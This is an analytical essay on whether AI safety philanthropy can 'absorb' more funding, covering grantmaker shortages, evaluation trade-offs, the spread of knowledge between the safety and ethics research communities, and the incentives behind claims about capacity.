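Agents could also reduce the future supply of those people. Suppose the nonprofit with ten experienced staff uses agents for all the work it would have given to newcomers. It gets more done this year, and its staff don't have to train anyone. But after eight years it still has at most ten people who can judge the work, when it could have had 50 or even 160. That would be a serious loss if people still have to do the judging. If agents learn to do it, the organization could grow by paying for more computing power, and the number of people it can absorb would matter much less.

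## What does the loose use hide?

Suppose a grantmaker tells a donor that AI safety cannot absorb another $100 million this year. The donor learns very little unless the grantmaker also says how good a use of the money would have to be to count and what the field is short of. Adler would have asked about both, and Cohen and Levinthal would have asked whether the people handing out the money could recognize a good project.

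### What the speaker leaves out

Grantmakers usually have a standard of return in mind, but they may not be able to explain it. In 2019 a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, commenting on the forum post *EA is vetting-constrained*, suspected that lowering the standard would be bad for the world, but did not want to explain why and could not easily have done so. The judgment may well have been right, but a donor cannot decide whether to accept a standard that nobody has explained.

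The donor also needs to know what is in short supply. The same grantmaker described people with a vague idea who needed help to sharpen it, plan the project and find a team. A bigger grant would not give them that help, but an experienced adviser might. In the same discussion, the manager of the EA Meta Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement itself, said the fund lacked mentoring and outreach. It had time to examine more applications than it received, so a donor who relied on the post's title and paid for more evaluators would not have helped it.

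Given more time, the field may be able to use a sum that it can't use now. In Chuzeville's scenario, it can use only a small part of the $6.84 billion on offer in 2028, but it can use that much every year from 2033 and more than twice as much by 2035. That later growth is of little use to a donor who expects dangerous AI systems by 2029.

Waiting is also risky for donors whose wealth is in AI companies. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely these companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would, if anything, have guessed higher. At 10%, a donor with $100 million in such shares faces an expected loss of $8 million from this risk, before counting any possible gains. Chen also reports a comment that funding may matter less if AI has stalled.

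The loose use sometimes hides who is supposed to absorb the money. Transformer has described several donor advisers as well placed to "absorb donations". An adviser can take in $50 million in an afternoon, but the money doesn't help researchers until the adviser passes it on. People can also assume that a whole field has no room for more money when only a few organizations are full. *EA is vetting-constrained* reports that one fund gave money to established groups that hardly needed it, and that the fund's grantmaker suggested they spend it on child care and better electronics. At the same time, the essay's author personally knew at least five founders who wanted money to grow.

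Even when an organization can clearly spend a grant, the grant may do no good. Coefficient Giving gave money to OpenAI, and a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* thinks the grant looks fairly terrible in hindsight. Others may disagree, since nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without it, but OpenAI's ability to spend the money is not evidence for either view.

Some of today's limits also result from earlier choices. By a former grantmaker's rough count, Coefficient Giving's staff for catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022, and grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 over the next three years. The same person thinks Coefficient Giving probably hired too slowly. It had some reason to be cautious, because a new grantmaker directs a lot of money and a busy manager cannot easily check every decision. But if it could have hired faster, the present shortage of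 grantmakers is weaker evidence of how much AI safety can absorb than of what one funder decided several years ago.

### Would anyone notice a good project?

Cohen and Levinthal's definition starts with recognizing the value of outside knowledge, but people who talk about absorbing money rarely mention a similar step. They tend to assume that somebody has already worked out which projects are good. But funders can count only the good projects they recognize. A grantmaker who misses the merit in half the proposals will sincerely report that there are too few good ones. A grantmaker who judges perfectly but receives poor proposals will report the same thing, so the donor cannot tell whether the problem is the grantmaker's judgment or the proposals.

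*EA is vetting-constrained* tried to explain why so few new organizations were getting money when the movement had billions of dollars and plenty of talented people looking for work. Grantmakers may have examined the new organizations and thought they weren't good enough, or they may have lacked the time or expertise to find out and chosen established groups as the safer option.

The author suspected both, and offered two anecdotes in support of the second. One funder invited a startup to an interview and then rejected it, explaining that the funder lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and so had to "rely more on the strength and quality of references". Another startup approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and had still not replied.

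These are only two anecdotes, and the author had ties to projects that needed money. Grantmakers who replied agreed only in part. The Meta Fund's manager had funded about a quarter of applications and was reasonably confident that half fell short. The rest seemed borderline, and further investigation confirmed the first impression. The fund seems to have had little trouble evaluating applications, though the manager may have been wrong about some of the rejected half. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker thought the post was roughly on the right track. Some of the easiest grants had already been made, and each new one took more work because the case was confusing or the staff did not know the people.

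Commenters disagreed about how much a grantmaker needs to know about a subject to judge a project in it. One thought the real shortage was of senior experts with good judgment. Extra staff at the funders would help less than people expected, this commenter argued, because they would all have to consult the same few experts. Another pointed out that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in the fields they invest in, and that many funders also judge a project largely by its founders.

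Scott Alexander, the commenter who named five groups that could each absorb another $10 million, made a similar argument in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recruits people from the community, sometimes including Alexander, as temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and direct millions of dollars. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if grantmaking is so hard that SFF does more harm than good, SFF should stop.

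Coefficient Giving's grantmaker replied that SFF mostly chooses among applicants, whereas many of the people Coefficient Giving wants to hire would help start new projects. The grantmaker also had private information that counted against some of SFF's choices. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why temporary staff couldn't handle more of the ordinary applications. Someone with good general judgment can probably tell whether an established group is well run, but to see that a student's strange proposal would solve an important problem, they would need to understand the problem, or at least know which expert to trust.

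Grantmakers who rely on references tend to fund people whom other funders already know. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum predicts that a large increase in funding will make this worse, because judgment will become scarcer than money and overworked funders will copy one another and favor polished proposals. The post offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible. Cohen and Levinthal mention a similar trap, described by Barbara Levitt and James March, in which an organization does well enough with an inferior method that it never gets enough practice with a better one. A funder that always backs well-known groups gets better at judging them, and because its grants go reasonably well, it has little reason to learn to judge anyone else.

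Funders do sometimes recognize an unlikely project. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a side project by some students connected with a Stanford initiative, which became the MATS fellowship. But outsiders cannot tell from a funder's successes how many equally good projects it rejected. They have little else to go on, because according to one critic on the forum, the major AI safety funders use no formal criteria for most applications in AI governance. The critic sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders and reports that none of their corrections changed this point. Written criteria would not by themselves improve anyone's judgment, but if two grantmakers used them to score the same 50 proposals separately and often disagreed, donors would know that at least one was missing good projects or approving bad ones.

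### Are there only 30 to 60 evaluators?

People in these discussions often repeat that only 30 to 60 people in the world evaluate AI safety grants. In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving came up with that figure in 20 minutes and called it a low-confidence estimate. Counting program leaders, advisers and people in similar roles would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. If funders give a billion dollars a year, that averages about $33 million per evaluator with 30 evaluators, or $11 million with 90. The group is small either way, but that doesn't prove it is too small.

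One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* doubted the title's claim. Extrapolating from an older estimate, the commenter guessed that 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety, or 28 for each of about 50 grantmakers. If an average organization has ten staff, that is about three organizations per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and do not need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with the number of people who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. That is a fair point, but nobody knows how many such people there are.

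Aaron Scher, another commenter, asked when a grantmaking organization would ever say it had enough grantmakers. If money and strong applicants were both plentiful, existing staff could approve more applicants with less scrutiny. Scher thought the situation was closer to plenty of money and few strong applicants, which would leave extra grantmakers with little to evaluate. They would be useful mainly if they could create good projects by recruiting founders, and Scher had not seen enough evidence that this works. Coefficient Giving reports strong success with it so far, but donors would need to see the results to judge.

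Whether funders should hire more evaluators or just evaluate more quickly depends on how much damage a bad grant does. Suppose 100 groups each ask for $1 million. Forty would each do $3 million worth of good, and the other 60 would do none. The funder's staff have time either to study 20 randomly chosen proposals thoroughly or to look briefly at all 100. They always judge a proposal correctly after studying it thoroughly, and are right four times out of five after a brief look.

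| | Study 20 thoroughly | Look briefly at all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects funded | 8 | 32 |
| Bad projects funded | 0 | 12 |
| Cost of the grants | $8 million | $44 million |
| Net gain if bad projects do nothing | $16 million | $52 million |
| Net gain if each bad project does $5 million of harm | $16 million | −$8 million |

The brief method is much better if bad projects only waste money, but worse if each does more than $3 million of harm, for example by turning politicians against sensible rules. So a funder with plenty of money has a good reason to keep evaluating slowly only if it thinks bad grants often do harm. The former grantmaker who made the 20-minute estimate says AI safety funders have become less rigorous over the past year.

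More evaluators may be hard to find. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, grantmaking has no well-developed talent pipeline. But when Coefficient Giving advertised for grantmakers and senior generalists in 2026, over 1,500 people applied, according to a rejection email one applicant posted. Perhaps few of them could judge projects well, or Coefficient Giving could not tell which of them could.

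Funders can also save their existing evaluators time. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists a new fund, Lightcone Commons, that uses SFF's process but aims to make applying and evaluating faster and to run four rounds a year.

### Does AI safety use knowledge from other fields?

Cohen and Levinthal's original question also applies to AI safety researchers. Do they recognize useful work from other fields and use it? They clearly do this with machine learning, since they publish at its main conferences and study its methods. AI ethics is a better test, because its researchers study many of the same systems but concentrate on accountability and on discrimination and other harms that AI already causes.

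Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same group, safety or ethics. But about half of these authors had matched keywords from both fields, so many researchers do not belong wholly to either.

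Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of these chains, which makes them look like the gatekeepers Cohen and Levinthal described. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration would therefore exist even if the two fields were thoroughly mixed, because a few people have many co-authors. Co-authorship is also a weak measure of absorption, since a safety researcher can learn from an ethics paper without working with its authors.

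For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave nearly all of them two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously they engaged with the other field and one for how far they combined ideas from both. Of these papers, 95.4% scored low on both, while only 2.1% of the safety papers and 1.2% of the ethics papers scored high on both. About 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers never referred to the other field.

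Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves. At first their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons seemed sound. Changing scores this way would raise agreement even if some of the changes were mistakes.

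The meaning of the 95.4% also depends on the scoring. A safety paper that borrows a technique from ethics purely as a method scores low on combining ideas, but borrowing a useful technique is what Cohen and Levinthal meant by absorption. Many papers also address questions that don't require the other field. Someone who studies how a network stores facts may have nothing to learn from a paper on bias in hiring.

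Even so, researchers in the two fields probably miss things that would help them. Researchers in both have argued that tests of AI systems often fail to measure what their designers intend, but they have no joint account of what a good test would show. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite a finding that methods to reduce toxic output can bias a model against marginalized groups, which a team working on safer models would want to know. None of the 59 papers that scored high on both scales dealt with robustness against attacks, while about a fifth of the low-scoring papers did. When researchers engage with the other field, they mostly discuss values and governance rather than engineering.

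AI safety may be no more insular than neighboring fields. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) reports that researchers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision cite their own communities 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they chose papers at random. How insular AI safety looks also depends on how broadly one defines it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that peer-reviewed safety research covers a wide range of risks, so anyone who includes that research will probably find more outside influence than someone who looks only at a few laboratories and forums.

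There is less evidence about the social sciences. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) reports that papers with social scientists or humanities scholars among their authors devoted an average of 20.9% of their sentences to societal matters. Only 8% of papers by computer scientists alone had a societal question at their center. But these figures cover AI research in general, and people who already care about societal questions may be more likely to invite a social scientist to join them.

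The evidence on AI safety's absorptive capacity for knowledge is therefore thin. Safety and ethics researchers mostly publish separately, but that could be because they cannot follow each other's work, dislike it, or have correctly judged it irrelevant. None of these studies covers grantmakers, whose ability to recognize outside knowledge affects what everyone else gets to work on.

### A research group offered three times its budget

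A hypothetical research group spends its annual budget of $4 million on 20 tests of whether AI models deceive their users, at $200,000 each. A donor offers to triple the budget.

The donor first asks what the extra $8 million would achieve. The group has a waiting list of 60 tests that governments and companies have requested, and experienced staff with time to supervise newcomers. With the money, it could run 35 more tests a year, at an average cost of about $229,000. The donor thinks a test is worth up to $300,000, and even the most expensive of the 35 would cost less than that. In the development economists' sense, the group can absorb all the money.

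Then the donor asks what the group could learn from outside. A researcher has just shown at an AI ethics conference that tests of this type often detect a model's reaction to negative words instead of deception. Nobody in the group has studied measurement or attends that conference. One engineer sees the paper's title, assumes it is about fairness and doesn't read it. In Cohen and Levinthal's sense, the group has almost no absorptive capacity for the knowledge it most needs. The extra money would not change this, because the group plans to hire more engineers with the same training.

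The donor should reconsider the first answer in light of the second. If the flaw makes half the tests worthless, the extra money buys 17 or 18 useful tests a year at about $457,000 each, far more than the donor thinks they are worth. The group assumed its tests worked when it made its estimate, and nobody there knew enough to question that assumption.

The donor might do better to first spend $250,000 on a measurement specialist and some of the engineers' time to learn from that person. If this fixed the tests, the remaining $7.75 million would buy about 34 good ones.

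A group can also learn quickly without being able to use much more money. Five statisticians who read widely might grasp the ethics paper at once and change their methods within a month. But if none of them wanted to manage anyone, they could do little with three times their budget.

### Is the loose use harmless?

People often give words new meanings, usually without causing trouble, and the capital sense of "absorptive capacity" is older than Cohen and Levinthal's. A driver told that a bridge can't take any more traffic doesn't need to know what delay the engineers consider acceptable. Colleagues at a grantmaking organization may share a standard of return and have no reason to repeat it in every conversation. When Alexander and the Coefficient Giving grantmaker meant different things by "absorb", a single reply made the difference clear.

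The loose phrase can also be good advice for donors. Someone who suddenly becomes rich may want to give everything away within a year, and "the field can't absorb that much" is a quick way to suggest patience. Explaining diminishing returns, scarce managers and the cost of a bad grant would take much longer and might leave the donor with the same message.

But a donor who reads that AI safety is full cannot always ask what the writer meant, and may choose another cause without ever learning that the claim was only about this year and one funder's standard. Waiting to give can also be a mistake, because if donors hold back money that would have trained supervisors or evaluators, the field will be able to use less money next year and the warning will seem to have been right.

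### Who gains from saying that capacity is low or high?

A funder with unspent money has a reason to say that capacity is low, as the World Bank did in 1949. Established groups also benefit from this claim, because they look like safer choices if donors think few others can use money well. Training programs benefit from a more specific claim, that the field could use far more money if somebody first paid to train people. Grant applicants have an incentive to say that the field can already use much more money. So do donor advisers, who direct more money if their clients believe this.

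Coefficient Giving reports both unfunded projects and a shortage of grantmakers, and it can use both claims to justify hiring. One commenter accused it of playing status games by advertising a shortage and then rejecting nearly everyone. But 1,500 applications do not prove that enough of the applicants could do the job, and the claims could be true even if they serve the funder's interests.

Donors learn more when grantmakers say something that does not help their own case for a larger staff. In 2019, the Meta Fund's manager volunteered that the fund could have examined more applications than it received, and confirmed a year later that it still could. That is good evidence about one small fund with about a dozen applications per round, but the manager thought other areas were different.
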